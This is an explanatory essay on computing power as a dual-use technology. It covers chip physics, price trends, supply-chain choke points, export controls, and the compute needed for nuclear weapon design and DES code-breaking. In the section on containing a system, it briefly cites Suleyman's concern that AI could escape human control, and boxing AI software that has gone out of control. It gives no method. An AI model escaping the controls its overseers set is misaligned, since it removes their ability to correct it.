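# Computing power as a dual-use technology: containment and the spread of strategic capability

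## Computing power, dual use and containment: the basic terms

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of machines to do arithmetic. Weather services, banks and film studios buy it, and so do armies, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories. It has become steadily cheaper for sixty years, and for about as long some governments have tried to keep the best of it from their rivals. Artificial intelligence has made control of computing power more important, because developers found that models generally perform better with more of it. CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI as a triad of data, algorithms (the procedures by which a program learns) and computing power, and sees computing power as a point of leverage between nations. That leverage depends a good deal on the type of hardware and how people use it.

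### From transistor to data centre

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch in which a small voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A handful of transistors wired together can carry out a single step of logic, and thousands can multiply two numbers. A chip is a small piece of silicon on which a factory has formed many transistors at once, and a leading processor has tens of billions of them.

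Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites manufacturer specifications that put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for AI, at about 990 trillion FLOP/s. That figure is for numbers stored in 16 binary digits, which is precise enough for most AI work. Physical simulations often need 64 digits, and the H100 is more than ten times slower at that precision, so a FLOP count can mislead if it omits the precision.

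An outside estimate puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues assume that a chip achieves about 30% of its peak performance in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (0.3 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) seconds, or a little over 2,000 years. Twenty thousand H100s working together would need about 39 days.

A data centre is a building that holds thousands of chips, along with the network that joins them, their power supply and their cooling. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The largest sites cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

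AI developers use these machines for training and inference. Training produces a model. To train a language model, software has the model predict the next word in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The final numbers are the model's weights. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed while the chips compute an answer to a question.

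Training a model takes far more compute than producing any single answer, but across millions of users, producing answers (inference) takes more in total. Google reported that inference took 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and Amazon's cloud business put the share at 90%. The gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run one copy matters most for any attempt at control. Sastry and colleagues guess that one copy may need only a few dozen chips, so someone who obtains the weights could run the model with a small fraction of the compute used to train it.

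### The same arithmetic for different ends

"Dual-use" describes goods with both civilian and military applications. Lorries and fertiliser qualify, but computing is dual-use to an unusual degree because its civilian and military uses rely on the same arithmetic. A weather forecaster divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculates, in short steps of time, how the air in each box responds to its neighbours. A weapons designer does something very similar with metal and hot gas inside a warhead. Training a neural network means multiplying large tables of numbers. All three jobs break down into additions and multiplications, so the same processor can be used for both weather forecasting and warhead design. The US Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, is also a major buyer of supercomputers for open science.

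Rand (2023), in *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies*, points out that defence analysts class advanced computing systems as enabling technologies, meaning that many military operations depend on them although they are not themselves weapons. Her example is the drone swarm, a fleet of small aircraft that coordinate their movements by computer. Farmers and rescue services can use swarms, but an army might also use one to overwhelm an enemy's defences, and it may well adapt software that a private company wrote for farmers. Every attempt to restrict computing therefore burdens a much wider range of firms than the arms industry.

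Inspectors can learn a good deal about the purpose of uranium by measuring its enrichment, because power stations mostly burn fuel enriched to a few per cent, while weapons need something near 90%. No comparable measurement exists for processors, and the hardware in a hospital's AI cluster may be identical to the hardware in an army's. Inspectors can still tell a data-centre AI chip from a phone chip. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule can cover them and leave nearly all other electronics alone.

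### Three meanings of containment

Writers on this subject use "containment" for at least three aims, often without saying which.

The oldest sense of containment is the containment of a rival state. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 1947 under the name "X", the American diplomat George Kennan called for a "patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. Kennan was concerned with Soviet power as a whole. Applied to computing, containment has the narrower meaning of denying a rival a capability. In the 1970s, according to Rand, American and British officials agreed to restrict the flow of high-end computers to the Eastern Bloc but disagreed about low-end ones.

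Containing a technology means keeping it from spreading to anyone else. The best-known recent definition comes from *The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023), whose first author, Mustafa Suleyman, co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. It defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Suleyman and Bhaskar doubt that anyone has this ability, and argue that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use until it is everywhere. Suleyman's later essay *Containment for AI* (2024) gives the example of the printing press, which went from one press in Mainz in the 1440s to around a thousand across Europe fifty years later. The pattern is real, but the sample is biased, since a technology is called "foundational" largely because it has spread. The argument is a good reason to expect useful and profitable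 technologies to spread, but it is much weaker evidence of how long a determined group of states can delay one of them, and that delay may be most of what matters for policy.

The clearest example of an attempt to contain a technology is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but the sources interpret its history differently. Suleyman calls it at best a "very partial and uneasy exception", citing the thousands of warheads still deployed and the long list of accidents and near misses. Sastry and colleagues stress the low rate of proliferation and that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly eighty years. Suleyman's evidence mostly concerns dangers among states that already have the bomb. Sastry and colleagues' interpretation fits better as an account of whether the technology spread, because only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

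Containment of a system means keeping one machine or program within limits that people have set. A common example is running a powerful model on computers with no connection to the outside world. Axios, in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), reported Suleyman's view that AI needs to be contained so that it does not escape human control. In his essay, Suleyman distinguishes his programme from both Kennan's doctrine and sealing AI in a box, though he would want the box for malicious AI software that had gone out of control.

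These aims are distinct and sometimes conflict. A government might deny chips to a rival while its own companies publish model weights for anyone to download, so that it tries to contain the rival but lets the technology spread. Denial can also speed up the spread of chipmaking, because a state that cannot buy chips has a stronger motive to learn to make them. A laboratory may also prevent its own model from leaking while competitors build equivalent ones.

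### What makes compute governable

Compute comes up under all three headings because it is the part of AI that governments can most easily control. Sastry and colleagues attribute this to four properties of compute.

- **Detectability.** Tens of thousands of chips need tens of megawatts, large buildings and permits, all of which are hard to hide. An owner could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal the work going on in it. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, note a partial remedy: inference involves constant internet traffic with customers, whereas training usually reads data stored on the spot, so operators can learn something about a job without looking at its contents.
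- **Excludability.** Anyone who wants to use a chip must own it or rent it, and whoever holds it can refuse, if necessary by pulling out the cable. One user's work also takes up capacity that nobody else can use at the same moment.
- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Nobody can do this for the skill of a research team.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** Several steps in making advanced chips depend on one or a very few companies.

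The same paper rates the other ingredients of AI on the same scale. The ratings are the authors' judgements and aren't based on formal measurement, but the pattern is useful.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
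| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The last column presents a problem because developers use the most governable input, computing power, to produce a file that is hard to detect and measure. Control over chips is therefore most effective before training ends. After that, containment depends largely on how well the developer guards the file.

The four properties apply to compute in large quantities and weaken as the quantity shrinks. A few dozen chips in a rented room attract little notice and are easy to obtain. The properties also bear only on whether controlling compute is feasible, and governments could use the same controls for surveillance or to entrench the leading companies. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that several of the report's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and they call suspicion on that account healthy.

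### Between uranium and software

Sastry and colleagues compare chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In both cases, turning the raw material into the dangerous product takes a long, expensive industrial process that outsiders can watch. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer. Each of the dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinate their nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59.

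The comparison between chips and uranium also fails on detection and price. Border guards can detect uranium with instruments because it is radioactive, but a crate of processors gives off no such signal. The difference in price is larger. The computing speed that a dollar buys in AI hardware doubles roughly every two to two and a half years, which multiplies it by 16 to 32 over a decade. A project that only a government could afford at the start may be within reach of a mid-sized company at the end. Centrifuges made uranium enrichment much cheaper than it was in the first plants, but its price has not kept falling as fast as that of computing. Physics also sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb. AI has no known minimum of this kind, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given result. Limits on chips therefore start to go out of date as soon as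 officials publish them, unlike limits on uranium, which can stand for decades.

Software is at the other extreme, because once somebody has posted a program or a set of weights, others can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Rand adds that software gives regulators no physical object to track. In the 1970s, American officials tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method. Published weights have no good parallel in nuclear history. A group that steals a bomb design still has to find uranium and engineers, whereas a group that downloads weights has the working product and needs only enough chips to run it.

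Customs officers can stop chips because they are physical objects, but a determined buyer can get the same capability for less money every year, and what the chips produce can be copied to a disk and carried away. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may determine when a capability becomes available, and to whom, more than whether it ever does. If they are right, each attempt at containment since the Cold War is better judged by what it could withhold, from whom, and for how long than by whether it worked or failed.

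## How computing became cheap while chip factories became scarce

How long a control on computing can last depends a good deal on how fast computers get cheaper and how many firms can build them. For sixty years, chipmakers have put more and more transistors on each piece of silicon, which engineers call semiconductor scaling. The cost per transistor fell for most of that time, but almost every step needed a more expensive factory than the one before.

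### Moore's cost curve

Moore's law began as an argument about cost, though popular accounts treat it as a claim about speed or the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore made the argument in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), when he ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor. A chip's silicon and package cost about the same however few components they hold, so adding components lowers the cost of each. But each extra component is also another chance of a defect that ruins the whole chip, and beyond some number of components the losses outweigh the savings. Moore estimated that this number, at which the cost per component is lowest, was 50 in 1965 and had been doubling about every year.

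Moore drew his line through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Extending it by a decade gave 65,000 components per chip in 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its level within five years. Integrated circuits were dual-use from the start. Moore described them as almost mandatory in new military systems when most commercial computer makers were still designing machines that used them or had just begun producing them.

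Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, analyzed the causes of the trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He estimated that maximum chip complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness, meaning that engineers had learned to fill silicon once used for insulation and wiring. Because designers can fill wasted space only once, Moore expected at most another factor of four from this source. He therefore predicted that doubling would slow to once every two years by the end of the 1970s.

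A number that doubles every two years doubles 25 times in fifty years, which multiplies it by 2²⁵, or about 34 million. A microprocessor of the mid-1970s had roughly 5,000 transistors, and 34 million times that is about 170 billion, which is the right order of magnitude for the largest AI processors now on sale. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over the same fifty years, growth would be only about a million-fold if each doubling took two and a half years, and about ten billion-fold if it took 18 months.

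### Why smaller transistors ran cool, and why that ended

Transistors give off heat, so a chip with ever more of them should eventually melt. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) explains that this didn't happen for decades because transistors could be shrunk without making the chip hotter. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out how to do this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974).

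The power that a switching circuit uses is proportional to C × V² × f. Here C is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers divide every dimension by k and divide the voltage by k as well. Capacitance falls by a factor of k, V² falls by k², and the smaller transistor can switch k times as often. Its power becomes:

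(C/k) × (V/k)² × (k × f) = C × V² × f / k²

Under Dennard scaling, dividing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by k reduces its area and power use to 1/k² of their former values. A chip can then fit k² times as many transistors in the same space without using more power per square millimetre. A typical step between generations had a k of about 1.4, which gave designers twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same heat.

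The industry followed the rule less closely than this suggests. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 review by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, shows that chipmakers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. They could do this because moving to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws most of its current only while switching, had saved enough power. They then lowered the voltage roughly in step with transistor size until the 130-nanometre generation of about 2001. Heat per unit area still rose about 30-fold, largely because designers doubled clock speeds with each generation, faster than the transistors themselves improved.

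Then the supply voltage stopped falling. It has to stay well above the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on, and lowering that threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is supposed to be off. The leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help. Figures from Horowitz and colleagues for one case imply that leakage rises about tenfold for every 80 millivolts cut from the threshold. Current was also leaking through the insulating layer inside the transistor, which had become only a few atoms thick.

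With V fixed, power per transistor is (C/k) × V² × (k × f), so it no longer falls, and doubling the number of transistors in a given area doubles the heat. Even if the clock speed stays the same, heat per unit area rises by 40% a generation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) dates the break to about 2004, when chips reached the few hundred watts of heat that a mass-market machine can remove. Transistor counts kept rising, but the committee found that the performance of a single processor had grown about 100-fold per decade before then and expected it to grow only about 2-fold per decade afterwards. It used clock speed as its measure of performance, which exaggerates the break somewhat because processors also came to do more in each clock cycle.

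### More arithmetic without faster clocks

Chipmakers had more transistors than they could run at full speed, so they put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Two cores at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage drops by a fifth, the two cores together use 64% of the original power (2 × 0.5 × 0.8²).

This works only if the job divides into parts. The National Research Council committee worried that most software did not, because programmers had written it as a sequence of steps and converting it had proved extremely hard. The worry was fair for ordinary software, but neural networks were an exception. They rely on multiplying large tables of numbers, which involves a vast number of steps that don't depend on one another. Graphics processors (GPUs) already had many simple arithmetic units for computing the pixels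 of an image. Sastry and colleagues trace the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first researchers who trained neural networks on GPUs.

Designers also reduced numerical precision. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers needs roughly a quarter of the silicon of one that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. Physical simulations can seldom use such low precision, so the cost of computing has fallen faster for AI than for weapons design.

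Another route was to build a processor from several chips. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, can expose only about eight square centimetres at a time, and the largest processors have reached that limit. In advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts several chips side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring, often with stacks of memory next to them. Moore had suggested in 1965 that large systems might be cheaper to build from separately packaged parts. Packaging also lets a firm use the newest process only for the parts that benefit from it, which matters because some parts have almost stopped shrinking. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forum post, cites a finding about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips to other firms' designs. The on-chip memory cell in one version of its 3-nanometre process was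 identical to the one in its 5-nanometre process.

### What a dollar buys

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks it for graphics processors, adjusted for inflation and measured at 32-bit precision. In a chart of the same data, Ponce shows the best available card rising from about 0.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 2008 to more than 50 billion in 2022. At that roughly hundredfold gain over 14 years, price-performance doubled about every 2.1 years.

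The most recent trend is a little faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. The record is short, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

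The figures for the last quarter of 2025 show how much the value for money varies between chips.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Spending, billion 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 |
| All others | 2.42 | 9.00 |

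Google's and Amazon's chips look so good partly because Epoch AI counts them at what the companies pay to have them made, whereas its Nvidia figures include Nvidia's large profit margin. All the figures also use peak speeds from specification sheets. However, Epoch AI's measure multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so it leaves out gains from the move to shorter numbers. A developer who can work with half as many bits may gain more than the trend suggests.

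The price of a single chip has meanwhile risen. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts the price of a flagship Nvidia GPU at three times its level five years earlier, after inflation, and attributes the rise to scarcity. Scarcity is part of the reason, but the newer chip also does far more. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 did at its 2016 launch and has roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

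### Transistors that no longer get cheaper

The cost of each component, the quantity Moore originally considered, seems to have stopped falling more than a decade ago. Each new generation of chips used to cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. In 2014, Zvi Or-Bach argued that the cost had bottomed out at the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC had brought into mass production in 2012. He had a commercial interest in saying so, since his company, MonolithIC 3D, promotes another way of building chips. But TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* reports that Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging, supported his claim at an industry conference in 2023. Semiconductor Digest describes Shah's chart as showing a flat cost from 28 nanometres on, while Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes it as showing a slight rise.

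The evidence on the newest processes is thinner and suggests that costs are rising. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026), a consultant's analysis, estimates that cost per transistor is roughly flat through N3E, one of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes, and rises at its successors N2 and A16. Chipmakers don't publish these costs, so all such figures are outside estimates. Still, none of these analysts finds costs falling at anything like the old rate.

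Performance per dollar has kept improving anyway, because designers get more useful arithmetic out of each transistor by devoting more of the chip to multiplying tables of numbers and by connecting chips more tightly. Newer transistors also use less electricity, which matters a lot in a data centre that runs day and night. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019) also found, in three decades of microprocessor data, that shrinking slowed while better design and materials kept bringing users steady gains. Some of these gains are finite, as those from Moore's cleverness were. AI chips already do arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which leaves little room to reduce precision further.

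### The memory shortage of 2026

The cost of AI computing includes memory as well as processors. AI chips need a great deal of DRAM, the working memory that feeds them data, and its price has risen sharply. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026, on top of 45–50% in the quarter before. Manufacturers were moving production to memory for AI servers, which left less for other buyers.

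In the third quarter, global DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion, up 369% on a year earlier, while shipments had grown only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. These figures imply that the average price was about four and a half times what it had been a year earlier, though a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory probably explains some of the increase. The rise has since slowed. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a forecast of a further 10–15% increase in the fourth quarter. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading makers to cut supply by 30–50% for two or three quarters, which would widen the shortage in 2027.

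The effect on the price of AI computing as a whole is less clear, because Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total spending up by half between the two years. Those figures imply that spending on everything else (processors, buildings, power) would fall by about a tenth in 2027. That seems unlikely during a construction boom, so the 2027 figure is best read as a sign that memory's share will rise, not as a precise estimate. The shortage has certainly made memory more expensive, and it may well have slowed or interrupted the fall in the price of AI computing, but nobody has yet published a measurement that settles this.

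Small buyers are more exposed to rising memory prices than large ones. MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*, citing TrendForce, reports that long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half the memory being bought, and that North American cloud companies have signed multi-year agreements. Laptop and phone makers, meanwhile, can absorb little more of the extra cost.

### Fewer factories, at higher prices

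In the mid-1990s, a leading-edge chip factory cost $1 billion to $2 billion. The trade site Abachy now puts the cost at $20 billion to $30 billion. One extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine costs about $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware, and a large factory needs many of them.

Costs on this scale favour whoever sells the most. Suppose a company spends $25 billion on a factory and writes it off over five years, at $5 billion a year. If the factory processes 50,000 wafers (silicon discs that are later cut into chips) a month, the write-off comes to about $8,300 per wafer. If it runs half empty, the figure is about $16,700, excluding materials, power and staff. A rival with half the customers is therefore at a serious disadvantage, and it still has to find the money for the next generation. The National Academies' *Computer and Semiconductor Technology Trends and Implications* notes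 that Moore's law has always depended on revenues large enough to pay for the research behind the next step. Companies that design chips face a similar problem. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, wrote around 2022 that the fixed cost of moving a product to the newest process had grown so large that the product needed ever higher sales before its cost per transistor fell at all.

Companies dropped out of advanced chipmaking over successive generations. Roughly two dozen could make chips at 130 nanometres in the early 2000s. GlobalFoundries, one of the largest contract manufacturers, gave up on the 7-nanometre generation in 2018. For the current "2-nanometre" generation, SemiAnalysis names four companies with competing processes: TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus, a young Japanese firm. But IAPS estimates that TSMC alone makes about 90% of leading-edge logic chips, which perform calculations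 rather than store data. TSMC sells no chips of its own design, so it can pool orders from companies that compete with each other, which helps keep its factories full.

The factories' suppliers are fewer still. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation of machines, so it can print much finer lines. This light is hard to produce and even harder to direct. The machine makes it by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin each second. Because glass and air both absorb the light, the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the whole process in a vacuum. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Nikon and Canon sell lithography equipment that uses longer wavelengths, but neither has brought an EUV machine to market.

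High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is another bottleneck. It consists of stacked DRAM chips with thousands of vertical connections running through them, and it sits right beside the processor. AI chips need it because a model's weights have to move repeatedly from memory to the arithmetic units, and the processor sits idle while it waits for data. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. They are also the three largest makers of ordinary DRAM, which is why demand for AI servers has pushed up laptop prices.

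Strategists call a stage like this a choke point because it has so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls every later stage. Chip design is also concentrated, but less so. IAPS puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80–95%. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply a share of about 80% of spending and 73% of the computing performance sold, since Google's and Amazon's chips deliver more performance per dollar. Buyers have alternatives to Nvidia, but Google also sends its designs to TSMC, and TSMC depends on ASML, so competition among designers does little to reduce concentration in manufacturing and equipment. That explains why governments have aimed controls at chip-making equipment as well as chips, and why Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its advanced factories, matters so much to the balance of power between states.

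The spread of cheap computing and the concentration of chipmaking have the same cause. Finer transistors made computing cheap enough to sell to billions of people, and those sales paid for machines and factories that only a handful of companies could afford, which made transistors finer still. A firm that fell behind lost the income it needed to catch up. But many companies in many countries still make older chips, which are good enough for plenty of purposes, including military ones. A state that could buy only old processors could still compute, but at the P100's launch price it would pay about 37 times as much as a GB300 customer for the same amount of AI computing.

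## How much computing strategic uses need

If a state has to pay 37 times as much for AI computing as its rival, the effect depends on what it wants to compute. Threshold uses need a fixed amount of computing and gain little from more. For these, the handicap amounts to a delay of about ten years (a little over five doublings of price-performance), after which the state can do what its rival could do at the start. Nuclear weapon design is the main example. In code-breaking, cheaper machines help both the attacker and the defender. The same handicap reduces the length of the keys an attacker can break by only about five bits, and a defender can add that many bits to a key with almost no extra computing. In competitive uses, the advantage goes to whichever side has more or better computing, however much both have. The design of stealth aircraft comes close to this. Waiting doesn't help the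 weaker side in competitive uses, because its rival's computers improve too.

### Bombs designed with mechanical calculators

In 1945, "computer" was a job title at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Many of these computers were wives of the scientists and technicians. Each did one or two operations on a mechanical calculator, wrote the result on an index card and passed the card on. Sometimes the result determined who got the card next.

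The laboratory designed two weapons in this way, with some help from punched-card machines. The gun-type bomb fired one piece of uranium into another and was simple enough that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without testing the design first. The implosion bomb, which squeezed a ball of plutonium with high explosive, needed much more calculation and a full test.

A hydrogen bomb is harder to calculate, because the designer must work out how energy from a fission explosion reaches the fusion fuel before the whole device flies apart. The US Army built ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate ballistic tables, but according to the historian Robert Seidel, its first job was a calculation for the "Super", Edward Teller's proposed hydrogen bomb. The United States didn't test a thermonuclear device until 1952, partly because computers were scarce and partly because Teller's original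 design didn't work.

*The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, a history of supercomputing, distinguishes two kinds of computation in weapon design. Mesh computation is the cell-by-cell method that weather forecasters also use. Monte Carlo modelling follows large numbers of randomly chosen particle paths to estimate how a chain reaction grows. Both can use almost any amount of computing, and the two laboratories became leading customers for the fastest machines.

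Those machines were slow by later standards. Stretch, an IBM supercomputer that went to Los Alamos in the early 1960s, helped designers produce compact warheads for the Minuteman missile. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Stretch was less powerful than IBM's PS/2 desktop of 1987, and that Iraqi scientists used a PS/2 to design their bomb. The comparison probably overstates the PS/2's power, since desktops of that type were poor at decimal arithmetic, but within a few years ordinary desktops were better than Stretch at that too.

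### Worlton's argument and the replies

American officials nevertheless restricted supercomputer exports, partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In June 1990 Jack Worlton, a supercomputing specialist, attacked the reasoning behind these restrictions in a technical report on the "myths" about fast computers and nuclear weapon design. He had already questioned common beliefs about the field in *A Philosophy of Supercomputing* (Worlton 1981), a lecture he gave at a conference sponsored by the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories.

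In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) write that the belief that nuclear weapon design requires enormous computing power "is not and never was true". They cite Worlton's 1990 report in support. They argue that people with the right expertise could repeat the calculations of 1945 without any computer, and that a personal computer would make the work much easier. For more advanced weapons, they argue, data from nuclear tests matter more than fast machines, because designers build their models partly from test results.

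Opponents of the exports had already argued, in an April article in The Washington Post (1990), that sales to Brazil, Israel and India would help countries with secret weapon programmes. A fuller version, the Wisconsin Academy Review's *Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990), concedes that the lack of a supercomputer won't stop a country from making its first atomic bomb. But it argues that early designers made up for weak computers with tests, and that a state with a fast machine can do without most of them. It cites a Department of Energy estimate that designing the high-explosive part of a weapon took about 180 physical tests in 1955, compared with fewer than five by 1990.

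This is good evidence that computing saves money and time. It is weaker evidence about nuclear proliferation, because a state without fast computers can carry out many tests of the high-explosive part without a nuclear explosion, and these tests are much easier to hide than a nuclear blast.

The same article reports that a Cray supercomputer calculated the yield of the Manhattan Project design in 20 minutes, and that a team with 1940s calculators would need five years to do what the Cray did in one second. That ratio is plausible. A supercomputer of the time did at least 100 million operations per second, and five working years contain about 36 million seconds, so the team would have to complete about three operations per second. Thirty people could do that if each operation took ten seconds. At that ratio, the team would have needed 6,000 years to match the 20-minute run, but Los Alamos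 produced a working bomb in a little over two years. Its designers used much cruder calculations and found the yield by testing.

*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) records a different objection, which Senator John Glenn raised in 1989. Glenn warned that a state could acquire a nuclear arsenal without exploding a device, so the absence of observed tests should not reassure anyone. His point still holds despite Worlton's argument, because it concerns whether outsiders would notice a weapon programme. It applies less to a simple first bomb, since a state could already build a gun-type weapon without a test or a computer.

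### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

When designers cannot test, they need far more computing to develop lighter warheads or to find out whether an ageing one still works. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Until then, its weapon codes simplified the physics and used adjustable numbers, which designers tuned until the results matched a test. Such a code can be accurate for a weapon close to one already tested, but it predicts the effects of cracks or corroded metal poorly.

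Predicting those effects requires a model in three dimensions. With 1,000 cells in each direction, a one-dimensional model has 1,000 cells, a two-dimensional model a million and a three-dimensional model a billion. Finer cells also require shorter time steps, so halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional model multiplies the work by about 16.

In 1999, scientists at Livermore ran the first three-dimensional simulation of an exploding primary, the fission bomb that sets off a thermonuclear weapon. The run occupied an entire IBM supercomputer for 20 days and used 300 gigabytes of memory. Only a superpower's weapons laboratory had that much computing power at the time. A small company can now afford four Nvidia H100s, which together have enough memory for that run and a far higher peak speed on 64-bit numbers than the 1999 machine.

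The company could not buy the test data. Science & Technology Review (1998), Livermore's magazine, said that developers would have to check the new codes against non-nuclear experiments and records of past nuclear tests. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, while a new nuclear state has no tests to draw on. Goodman and colleagues judged that without test data, even the most powerful computer of 1995 would probably not be enough to design a second-generation weapon.

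They still thought export controls were useful against states that already had nuclear weapons, because those states could use fast computers to improve their designs and maintain confidence in old stockpiles. Congress was alarmed for the same reason in 1997, when American computers turned up in Russian weapons laboratories. But a state can reduce its need for computing by accepting a heavier warhead with more plutonium and a larger margin for error. Denying it fast computers is therefore more likely to affect how refined its weapons are than whether it has any.

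### Code-breaking and the price of one more bit

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of binary digits, or bits. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can try possible keys one by one until the message makes sense. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so the search takes up to 2^k trials, and half that on average.

Suppose the attacker has a budget B and each trial costs c. The attacker can afford B/c trials, which is enough to search every key of length k when

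2^k = B/c, or k = log₂(B/c).

Halving c doubles the number of trials and so adds one to k. If the cost of computing halves every two years, attackers gain one bit each time, or about ten bits in two decades. Defenders also gain, because cheaper computing lets them encrypt more data with longer keys.

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has a 56-bit key, and banks came to rely on it. Goodman and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that many small processors can split the search for a key, because each can try its own portion of the keys independently. They concluded that code-breaking could no longer justify limits on computer exports.

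In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, showed how little such a search cost by building a machine for under $250,000. Its more than 1,500 custom chips did nothing except test DES keys, together trying about 90 billion per second. DES has 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible keys, so a full search would have taken a little over nine days. The machine found the key to a public challenge message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys. Intelligence agencies with larger budgets could presumably have built something similar years earlier.

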